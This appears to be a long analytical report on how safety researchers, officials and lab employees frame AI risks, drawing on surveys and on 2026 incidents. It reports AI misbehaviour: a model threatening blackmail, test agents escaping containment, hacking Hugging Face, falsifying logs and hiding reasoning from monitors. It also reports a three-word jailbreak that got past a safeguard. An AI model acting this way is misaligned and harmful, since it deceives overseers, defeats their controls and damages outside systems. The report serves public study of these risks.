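However, a model can understand what people want and still not do it. In the test that Jack Clark described to Congress, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal an executive's affair, and nothing suggests that it had misunderstood a request. The incidents of summer 2026, when models under test got around the limits set on them and acted on outside systems, also weaken Turner's argument. They are evidence that capable systems can do things their developers didn't intend, but not that a system was concealing a long-term plan.

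Some people also doubt that a computer program could take over anything. Adam Gleave, another of McLean's interviewees, replied that an AI only as capable as Gleave could run as a thousand copies, all working constantly. Gleave guessed that no more than 100 people had worked on Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment. The comparison makes it easy to believe that such an AI could do serious damage. Taking control of the world would be much harder, because the AI would also have to defeat everyone who tried to stop it, including people with their own AI systems.

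### People trust an unreliable tool too far

An AI system with no aims of its own could cause a disaster by making a mistake at the wrong moment. If the system is usually right, the staff who use it may gradually check less of its output. When it then gets an unusual case wrong, somebody may act on the error before anyone notices. In a crisis between nuclear powers, the error might be a false warning of an attack.

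National security practitioners take this possibility seriously. Those who answered a separate set of questions about nuclear weapons feared an accident more than a deliberate act. When the whole panel ranked the risks of military AI, 62% put in their top three the risk that AI would speed up operational decisions beyond what human commanders can manage. In their written answers, some practitioners called current models error-prone, and one thought the government shouldn't use AI for national security or intelligence decisions at all. Of the UCL answers, 4.0% concerned poor performance and 3.0% uncritical use.

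Gillian Hadfield described to McLean how unreliable AI could damage a whole economy. In her scenario, AI systems that can't be relied on to follow social and legal rules become part of banking, law and other institutions. People then lose trust in those institutions and withdraw from them, as savers do in a bank run. Hadfield thought recovery would be difficult because nobody has an established way to rebuild trust.

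This failure model doesn't depend on any future leap in ability, so officials can study it in systems they already use. People tend to check a tool less as it improves, which weakens the main reason to discount the model, that the problem might shrink on its own as AI becomes more accurate. Suppose a system errs in 2% of cases and reviewers catch 90% of the errors, leaving 0.2% of cases wrong. If an improved version errs in only 0.5% of cases, but reviewers relax and catch only half of the errors, 0.25% of cases go wrong.

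Real reviewers may stay more alert than that, in which case better models would reduce the number of accidents. But organisations are likely to give more important decisions to tools that have performed well, so each remaining error would do more harm.

### People gradually hand over decisions

People could lose control even to a system that never made mistakes, by gradually handing over decisions to it as described earlier. Competition would drive this. If one company let AI choose its suppliers because the AI chose better, its competitors would have to do the same or lose business, until nobody was left who could judge the AI's choices. Armies and governments could face the same pressure.

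Daniel Filan, another of McLean's interviewees, imagined AIs running an economy that barely needed human input, even building the factories that make other factories. At some point, he thought, it would no longer make sense for people to be in charge. His best guess was that people would end up in something like a wildlife preserve, perhaps with Australia to themselves.

This worry is fairly common among officials. In the ranking of national security threats, 39% of practitioners included humans gradually ceding agency to AI, the same share as chose cybersecurity weaknesses in AI systems. One practitioner feared that people wouldn't fully understand what they had outsourced to AI, or which human skills had wasted away. Only 1.0% of the UCL answers mentioned disempowerment, but 2.3% mentioned the loss of skills and 1.9% a lack of human oversight. The UCL answers date from 2024, when far fewer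 organisations let AI carry out long tasks on its own.

People have delegated work to machines for centuries and have usually kept authority over them, so a sceptic might expect them to take decisions back if the results were bad. They could do this only while somebody still knew how to do the job, and a company that returned to slower human decisions would be at a disadvantage to competitors that didn't. It is hard to know in advance whether the sceptic is right, but an organisation can measure its own dependence by switching a system off for a day and seeing what its staff can still do.

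### The people who control AI seize power

Perfectly obedient AI could be dangerous if a few people controlled it. People seizing power have always needed soldiers to follow orders and civil servants to keep the state running, and the attempt fails if enough of them refuse. A company's leaders, a president or a group of generals might not need their cooperation if AI systems could do the same work. They could take control quickly, use AI surveillance to find their opponents and stay in power indefinitely.

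Alignment in the technical sense wouldn't prevent a coup carried out with AI, because the systems would be doing what their controllers intended. A model that refused to help would be a safeguard, but officials who worry that a model might refuse an order in the field would see the same tendency as a defect. A model could in principle refuse only unlawful orders, but the leaders of a coup would probably insist that theirs were lawful.

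Nora Belrose told McLean that power could become concentrated without a coup. Most people can contribute to the economy by working, which limits how poor the average person can become. If AI did everything better, that limit might disappear and extreme inequality could become permanent. Belrose put the chance of this at about 5%, compared with about 1% for an AI takeover.

Most attendees surveyed at the Summit on Existential Security wanted more work on the danger of people using AI to seize power. The organisers asked whether the community working on threats to humanity's survival should direct more or fewer resources to each of several risks. For this one, 43 of the 59 respondents said "more" or "much more", and the average was +0.78 on a scale from −2 to +2. For takeover by misaligned AI, the average was −0.14, a slight lean towards fewer resources.

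This doesn't show that they considered misaligned AI less dangerous, because the question was about changes to existing efforts. A respondent could want more work on a neglected problem without thinking it the biggest one. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misalignment, while those who expected it later leaned towards less. Some attendees had also read memos beforehand, including several in favour of more work on human takeover.

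One summit respondent expected national security officials to deal with AI-enabled bioterrorism, and so wanted the community to focus more on authoritarian takeover, which seemed more likely to come from those same officials. The practitioners themselves put less emphasis on abuses at home. A ban on using AI for mass surveillance was the least popular of the limits they considered, although 52% supported it. Concentration of power appeared in 3.9% of the UCL answers, slightly more than existential risk.

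A would-be dictator's opponents might have powerful AI too, since several companies and governments are developing it. This protection would weaken if one group got far ahead, or if a government took control of all the strongest systems in its territory. Belrose favoured open models partly because they would let everyone have an AI system. Belrose accepted that this would increase misuse, but didn't think the risk of terrorism outweighed the benefits.

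### AI as a tool and AI as an agent

The failures in five of the six models could happen even if AI never had aims of its own. Only the sixth, the misaligned system, requires AI to be more than a tool. Field found that experts' beliefs tend to divide around this question into two clusters, which Field calls "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent".

People who hold the tool view tend to think that future AIs won't have their own goals, that others overstate catastrophic risks, and that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI. They also tend to want AGI sooner. Those who hold the agent view expect advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. They are also more familiar with safety research concepts and more likely to work in the field.

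These are patterns in the answers, not separate camps. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was statistically significant and at least 0.25, a threshold low enough that many people probably hold a mixture of the two views. Someone can also think of AI as a tool and be very worried about terrorists or dictators using it.

The table gives each group's average agreement before respondents read anything about AI safety, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

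| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| People overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
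| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Some AIs may deserve moral concern for their own welfare | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |

Safety researchers' average score for the claim that people can always turn AI off was 1.29, close to the lowest possible. If seven of them answered, as the averages suggest, at least five strongly disagreed and nobody agreed. Academics and people in industry were much nearer the middle but also leaned slightly towards disagreeing. Across the whole survey, 35% agreed with the claim.

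A company can easily switch off a chatbot that runs only in its own data centre, but an off switch would be useless if the system hid its behaviour so well that nobody saw a reason to use it.

Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, has complained that many people in the industry dismiss the danger by saying "we can always unplug it". The small industry group in Field's survey was less confident. Respondents who wanted AGI soon trusted the off switch more (an average of 3.4) than those who never wanted it (1.8). Trust in the switch may make some people want AGI, but the influence may also run the other way.

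The groups were much closer on whether advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation. Their averages ranged only from 3.35 to 3.71, a difference that could easily be due to chance in such small groups. They therefore seem to disagree less about whether such drives will emerge than about whether people could still stop a system that had them. People in industry leaned towards agreeing both that future AIs will have no goals of their own and that self-preservation drives will emerge, a combination that doesn't fit neatly into either cluster.

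Some national security practitioners wanted the government to see AI as a strategic environment that changes deterrence, escalation and the time available for decisions, rather than as a tool. They did not treat AI as an agent either. Even if a government chose not to buy AI, it would still have to cope with rivals that make decisions at machine speed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that "experts urge" this view, although only some respondents argued for it in their written answers.

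### What people would do first

Lab leaders who fear biological misuse made one of the most specific requests in a June 2026 letter, which asked Congress to require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen orders and keep sales records. Some sellers already screen voluntarily, and a few of them signed the letter, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. Screening would help regardless of which AI model an attacker used, and people who expect AI to fail in other ways would have little reason to oppose it.

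Other responses to misuse are more divisive. Restricting access to powerful models could keep terrorists from using them, but it would also leave fewer people in control of the models. Someone who feared a seizure of power might want to widen access instead.

These fears conflict most sharply over whether to speed up or pause. Someone who mainly fears a Chinese lead in AI would develop the technology and put it to military use as quickly as possible. Someone worried that an AI could have hidden aims would slow down until researchers could detect them. Keeping people in charge of decisions would also take time, which is a disadvantage in a race.

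A group's typical fear only partly predicts what its members would do. Only three of McLean's 17 safety experts advocated slowing AI development, and Turner regarded proposals for a pause as a panicked response to baseless fears. When practitioners had to choose between speed and safety, 38% preferred a balance, 32% leaned towards safety or strongly prioritised it, and 29% favoured speed to some degree. The table lists a direct response to each failure model, along with opposing responses.

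| Failure model | First action | Opposite action, and the fear behind it |
|---|---|---|
| An adversary misuses AI | Screen DNA and RNA orders; restrict access to the most dangerous models | **Spread access** (seizure of power) |
| A rival state gains the lead | Speed up development and military use | **Pause** (misaligned system); **delay use until tests are complete** (unreliable tool); **keep slower human decisions** (gradual handover) |
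| A misaligned system hides its aims | Pause or slow development until tests can detect hidden aims | **Speed up** (rival state) |
| People trust an unreliable tool too far | Test systems independently and have people check their output | **Adopt systems quickly** (rival state) |
| People gradually hand over decisions | Reserve important decisions for people and maintain their skills | **Automate decisions to keep up** (rival state) |
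| The people who control AI seize power | Spread access and put those in control under outside oversight | **Restrict access** (misuse) |

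## How the groups responded to the same events in June and July 2026

Two events in the summer of 2026 showed how some of the people surveyed act on the fears they report. On June 12, the US government restricted two Anthropic models because of what foreign users might do with them. In July, OpenAI agents being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. The first event was about misuse and the second was about AI acting outside its limits, so the reactions give some idea of whether people treat those dangers differently.

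### The June export-control order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a few trusted organisations for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon found a way around one of Fable's safeguards, and the White House heard about it. On June 12 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check users' nationality.

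Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, emphasized the bypass instead. He alleged that Dario Amodei had refused to fix it and argued that anything that let people operate a cyberweapon had to be serious, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). An unnamed source gave a third explanation to Albergotti (2026), who reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials also suspected a China-linked group had already used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this suspicion in their conversations about the order.

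Anthropic disputed both the danger and the process. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the bypass a "narrow potential jailbreak", a trick that gets a model past its safeguards for one limited purpose. Anthropic said it supported letting the government block unsafe releases, but under a transparent process set out in law. In later tests, it found that less capable models could identify the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw.

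Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Anthropic had asked to review Amazon's report, said that Fable refused to review code for security problems but produced repairs when the researchers simply wrote "fix this code" (Kahn 2026, *‘Fix this code’*). She argued that defenders need exactly this kind of help and that any attempt to block it would weaken the model for them. About 100 cybersecurity professionals signed an open letter against the order. They described models of this class as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, SC Media reported.

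Most of these critics were cybersecurity specialists rather than AI safety researchers, and they mainly asked what Fable added to the tools attackers already had. Someone could accept their answer and still want the model withdrawn. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI risk, concluded that there had been no jailbreak but that Anthropic should have taken Fable down anyway.

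Officials and engineers may also have been reacting to different features of the same jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four things: how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks they work for, how little effort an attack would then take, and how easily someone could discover them. "Fix this code" scores low on added ability, because weaker models can do the same, but high on ease of discovery, at least once newspapers had printed it. An official could reasonably be alarmed to hear that three ordinary words can defeat a safeguard, even if an engineer knows how little ability this adds.

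The order fits the fear that an adversary will misuse AI and the fear of a rival state. As written, it would have let an American criminal keep using Fable while cutting off a Canadian hospital's security team. That makes sense only if the main worry is foreign governments. On June 26, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again after his department evaluated "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

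The way the dispute ended fits a concern about misuse better. Anthropic trained a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and the government lifted the remaining controls on June 30. Such a filter makes hacking harder for everybody, but it wouldn't stop a foreign intelligence service from using the model for something else. Either way, the order is consistent with Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' finding that national security practitioners chose misuse by adversaries as a top threat more often than anything else. None of the reasons officials gave involved a model acting on its own.

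### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July incident began when OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack, using weaker safeguards than in its public products. OpenAI intended to keep the agents, which were separate copies of the models working on separate tasks, off the internet and out of contact with one another. They got around both restrictions and spent several days attacking Hugging Face, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. Later, some gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research computing. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, OpenAI's monitoring triggered an alert on July 19, and OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

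Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying why the agents had behaved this way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages, of which about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test, and they looked for a way to pass anyway. They soon worked out the answers they needed to submit, but they reasoned that the automated grader would also check how they had found them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

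This motive is much narrower than seeking power, but parts of the behaviour resemble the failure model in which a system hides its aims. The agents researched ways to falsify the records of their actions, and the investigators found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The agents were trying to fool an automated grader, and METR could explain this without assuming a longer-term plan. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised but joined in anyway, while others refused.

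METR disclosed the limits of its investigation. OpenAI set the dates in scope and could redact non-public information, and the investigators relied heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They did not check OpenAI's report, which describes the motive a little differently. OpenAI emphasizes agents searching online for solutions, although it agrees that many already had the right answer and kept going because of their theories about the grader.

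### What people called it and what they demanded

OpenAI changed how it described the incident within five weeks. In July it spoke of an "unprecedented cyber incident", and Sam Altman called it "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). On August 26 the company called it a "warning shot" and wrote that current models are capable enough to make loss-of-control incidents possible. Besides repairing the security holes, it had by then paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it planned to release, and was still holding back its largest planned run. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, also called the attack a major warning shot and thought it might be the last one.

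Officials mostly described the event as a failure by OpenAI. The Republican chair and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to Altman on July 31, in a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). They were concerned that the models had overcome OpenAI's controls and that the company had apparently not noticed in real time. They also asked about guardrails against misuse, which can fail to stop attackers and hinder defenders. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general (2026) wrote in early August about OpenAI's "unprecedented and alarming misconduct". A group of House members raised "potential negligence" in a letter published by Rep. Casar's office (2026).

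Alabama's attorney general later issued a subpoena over what the office called a massive data breach (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). In September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation (Shopifreaks, *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Bonta had approved OpenAI's restructuring a year earlier in an agreement that included security commitments. On November 16, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*).

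The European Commission has looked at OpenAI and Anthropic together because both disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October it had asked them how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. On December 4 Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

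| Who | Main description | Demand or action |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Warning shot; loss of control | Paused some training; required closer monitoring |
| METR | Misaligned agents, many with impossible tasks | Independent investigations of root causes |
| House cybersecurity subcommittee | Security failure | A briefing |
| Fifteen state attorneys general | Misconduct; dangerous products | Keep records, protect whistleblowers, stop the tests until shown to be safe |
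| Rep. Casar and colleagues | Possible negligence | The logs and other information |
| Alabama | Data breach | A subpoena |
| California | Inadequate safeguards | A lawsuit |
| European Commission | Doubts about containment and testing | Information, then planned formal investigations |

The different labels led the groups to ask for different information. Someone who suspects negligence wants to know what managers knew and when, so the attorneys general asked OpenAI to keep its documents. The Decoder reported that METR wanted to know whether particular training runs had taught the models to behave this way, and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause. To find out, researchers would need deep access to the models and the training data. OpenAI's emails would be of little use for that, and a congressional briefing would be unlikely to provide the access.

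"Faulty test" was a more common explanation for other incidents that summer. The Next Web reported that Irregular, a company that runs evaluations, had told Reuters that incidents involving Meta and Anthropic came from a misconfigured environment and were not escapes. The evidence from the OpenAI incident supports every label to some extent. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident. Safeguards also mattered, since OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software of its public product.

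Still, calling the incident a faulty test would do little to help prevent another one. OpenAI could remove every impossible task from its tests and still have a model that would break into another company when it gets stuck. Customers also set impossible tasks, usually without realising it. OpenAI seems to accept this, because it is now training its models to recognise broken tasks and either stop or ask for clarification.

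### Warning signs

Before any of this became public, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues had asked national security practitioners whether reliable warning signs would precede an AGI-like system. The practitioners split evenly, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical, and only 5% were very confident. Asked whether operators could detect an agent exceeding its limits, intervene and restore safe behaviour, 48% said it depended entirely on implementation, and 26% thought it would be difficult or impossible.

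In their written answers, some practitioners added that the government had no framework for acting on a warning sign. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues summarise this by saying that respondents "were clear" about it. That slightly overstates the finding, since the comments were optional and, in the detailed findings, they attribute the concern about loss of control to "a smaller but insistent group". One respondent expected signals but wondered whether people would be "sufficiently prepared for the larger event".

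In late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI's security team treated it as a security problem, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected system. The leaders handling the response did not know about the message board or understand the significance of agents communicating with one another. The tests then resumed, and the agents were in contact again by July 8. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some signs and failed to act on others.

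The incident could support both halves of the survey. Warning signs appeared weeks in advance, but a sign is not very reliable if the people who have to act on it don't recognise it. The written complaint about the lack of a process applies only in part, because OpenAI already had a response plan for AI safety incidents. But the leaders who handled the outage in July did not know what another team had seen in May, and the company is now adding clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern. The survey question was about signs of AGI, however, and the incident can't show whether those would be equally visible. The signs also look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. A large lab probably sees plenty of strange behaviour that comes to nothing, and OpenAI has not published how many similar observations were false alarms.

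OpenAI has since begun to expect staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It also calculated that its current monitoring of models' reasoning, which did not cover these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Officials have nothing equivalent. The Next Web points out that the companies themselves disclosed every incident that summer and that no regulator caught any of them. Officials therefore still depend on companies to notice a sign and decide it is worth reporting.

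The June dispute exposed a similar gap for misuse. Anthropic wrote afterwards that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. The Commerce Department had acted without one, three days after the models' release. In the July case, the House subcommittee sent its first letter ten days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, and California sued almost four months after the disclosure. Officials were slower in this case partly because the attack was over when they heard about it.

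### Beliefs or legal powers

Each of these bodies used the powers it had, and those powers may explain its response better than its beliefs do. Attorneys general enforce laws on consumer protection and data privacy, and no statute lets them sue an AI system for having the wrong goals. The Commerce Department can control exports, which in practice means what foreigners can use. Lutnick could have worried just as much about American criminals and still issued the same order. The accusations against OpenAI support this reading. Republican attorneys general and California's Democratic one disagree about a great deal, but they all accused the company of failing to protect people, as their job would suggest.

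The Commerce Department had never used this legal power before, according to an export-control expert quoted by Reuters. Other experts doubted that it applied, because customers reach these models remotely and the rules don't control remote access. In questions published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), House members asked whether the department had followed the required consultation process. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

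Officials who stretched a power that far probably thought the matter was serious, but it is harder to tell what concerned them most. In a Politico account quoted by IAPP, a senior White House official described the controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". This suggests that Anthropic's refusal mattered as well as the bypass. The administration had also been fighting Anthropic over military uses of Claude, although Sacks denied any connection to the controls.

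The attorneys general raised concerns beyond privacy and consumer protection, though they didn't have to. They wrote that OpenAI's "inability to control" its products might pose an imminent risk of irreparable harm, and they asked it to stop the tests until it could show they were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Iowa Attorney General's Office was blunter, saying, "The AI weaponized itself, which is extremely scary." At least some of these officials seem to have feared a loss of control over AI and used consumer law because it was the legal tool available to them.

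Legislators have more freedom because they can propose new powers. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in late July, would allow fines of up to $20 million a day for companies that refuse an order to shut a model down. Such a bill is better evidence of its sponsors' fears than a request for a briefing is, but only two of the 535 members of Congress are named as sponsors.

The federal executive is the only body that faced both events with the same powers. It used compulsion against Anthropic in June, whereas in early August the White House was pursuing voluntary cooperation, according to Park (2026), in *15 Republican State Attorneys General Issue Preservation Demand to OpenAI*. Misuse by foreigners may alarm the administration more than AI acting on its own, but the companies had also behaved differently. OpenAI had already begun stopping the tests, while by Sacks's account Anthropic had refused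 to fix or withdraw Fable. Export controls were also a poor fit for the July incident. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", but OpenAI never intended to release the model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

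## Disagreement inside each group, and the part played by interests

After the break-in at Hugging Face, Republican attorneys general accused OpenAI of being unable to control its products, while the Republican White House preferred to work with the company. Lab staff were divided too, and some warned about their own employers' work in stronger terms than most officials used. If people differ as much within the groups as between them, it is hard to predict what someone believes from the group they belong to. A sceptic might even argue that the groups differ more in what they stand to gain than in what they think.

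### Lab staff

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" is the best evidence of how widely lab staff agree. Its signatories argue that society may need to buy time, but that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that they are asking to prepare for a slowdown and aren't calling for one now.

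*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the public list saved on GitHub on July 28, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories (47%), OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62, although Google and Meta are much larger companies than Anthropic. Anthropic's staff may be more worried, or they may have shared the statement more widely among themselves. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. People who sign alongside their bosses take little risk, so a signature is weak evidence of dissent.

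Seventy signatories added public comments, and their reasons differ widely even within one company. One member of Anthropic's technical staff didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. An operations manager there called building things smarter than humans, without knowing how to control them, "an insane and suicidal thing to do". At OpenAI, an employee who works on pretraining was afraid of every path without a negotiated slowdown soon, but a colleague in robotics wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, a smaller lab, feared that many proposals for a pause would put AI under the control of a few people. The commenters' fears cover at least four of the six failure models, including misuse, and the statement was broad enough for all seventy to sign.

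Jacob Coxon signed while working at Anthropic and resigned in early September, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they expect rivals to be less responsible (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that Coxon considers the companies' safety work inadequate given the competitive pressure, but does not dismiss it as fake.

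Fortune (2026) counted this as at least the fifth prominent safety-related departure or mass statement from frontier labs since 2023. Unusually, current employees publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and later clarified that current models pose a low risk compared with future systems that could improve themselves. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

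Many people saw Hubinger's figure as either a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing" ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. But such numbers were not new. The Nobel-winning AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and Amodei had given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", a broader outcome. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical answer was 5% for extinction or something similarly severe.

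Axios suggests that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Outsiders hear it as if Boeing's head of safety had announced a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe. Their reading is fair if Hubinger meant the number literally. But an aircraft engineer could base the estimate on millions of flights, while Hubinger has no comparable record.

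By November, people inside the companies were arguing about systems they had already built. *Scoop — AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, who said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others thought the companies should stop training new models altogether.

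The sources gave two technical reasons. First, in reinforcement learning, a more capable model gets better at earning its rewards by cheating, even if that means bypassing safety guardrails. Second, researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch this behaviour, but the most advanced models now show less of it, and some have hidden it entirely or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Each problem makes the other worse, because cheating is harder to correct when nobody can see how the model decided to do it.

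OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. It also rejected one proposed solution, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The summer's attack on Hugging Face supports this point, since the model that led it was never meant for release. Alan Chan, of the think tank GovAI, similarly warned that models inside the labs often run without safeguards and without much safety testing (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

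Lab employees disagree about who among them is most worried. Marks thought senior people were, but several of the employees who spoke to Mills felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Both views could be right if senior researchers are more worried than the executives who decide what to release.

### Safety researchers

Among people at the summit who work on threats to humanity's survival, estimates of the danger from AI ranged from 5% to 95%. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so expected dates explain about 6% of the variation.

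Memos that attendees wrote for the summit point to deeper disagreements. Some thought alignment could be solved and that developers had substantially reduced the worrying signs in recent models. Others thought current models were misaligned in ways that would threaten humanity's survival in more capable systems. Attendees also disagreed about using AI to do alignment research. Some considered this workable, while others asked how it differed from building a superintelligence and hoping for the best. OpenAI and Anthropic are counting on AI to help make its successors safe, so researchers who support the strategy are closer to the labs on this question than to some of their colleagues.

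Timelines mattered more for priorities. Attendees who expected AGI soon were more supportive of additional work on misaligned takeover. This disagreement may shrink as the predicted dates approach. Attendees could also choose up to three fields that needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical safety research, while advocacy and policy were among the most popular choices.

One critic objected that the organisers had invited people with a shared outlook, who represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety, and that the reading list had promoted memos about human takeover. The organiser who ran the survey accepted that the attendees were a selected group, but replied that the attendees' votes had decided which memos became prominent and that many had probably answered the survey before reading them.

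Another commenter named several schools of thought outside the main circle, including campaigners for a pause, academic machine learning researchers and people around Anthropic, who are more favourable to racing. An attendee thought that about half of these schools were decently represented. Inviting more people from the other half could have changed the average estimate considerably, and would probably have widened the range of views about what to do. It could hardly have widened the range of estimates, which already covered nearly the whole scale.

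### Officials

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found the same kind of division among national security practitioners. About as many leaned towards speed as towards safety, although 12% strongly prioritised safety and only 2% strongly prioritised speed. In written answers, one respondent complained that "leadership has focused too much on the risk", while another saw AI "getting more powerful and dangerous sooner". Some wanted to put resources into arms control even at the expense of raw capability, while a vocal minority saw American dominance as the real opportunity.

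President Trump's statements that autumn varied almost as much. On September 14, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. Three weeks later, he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", according to the Washington Examiner. In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the country far behind China. On November 19, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

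These statements are less contradictory than they look. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump had described the supposed hoax as designed to help China. The November remark about guardrails also came with a condition about China. Someone whose main fear is a rival state could accept some safety rules and reject others, depending on how much they seemed to slow their own country down. The change in tone may therefore reflect a different judgement about particular measures rather than a new view of the danger.

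### Where the group labels still help

Group membership does predict some beliefs. In Field's survey, safety researchers trusted an off switch much less than academics and people in industry did.

Practitioners also agreed more on some questions than on the choice between speed and safety. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked which kind of AI system developers should prioritise, only 10% chose systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous. That combination is close to OpenAI's definition of the AGI it is trying to build. Nobody has put the same question to a representative sample of lab staff, but the companies' stated goals clearly conflict with what most of these practitioners wanted.

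Knowing someone's group is therefore fairly useful for predicting whether they trust an off switch, but much less useful for predicting whether they would support a slowdown.

### Could interests explain the differences?

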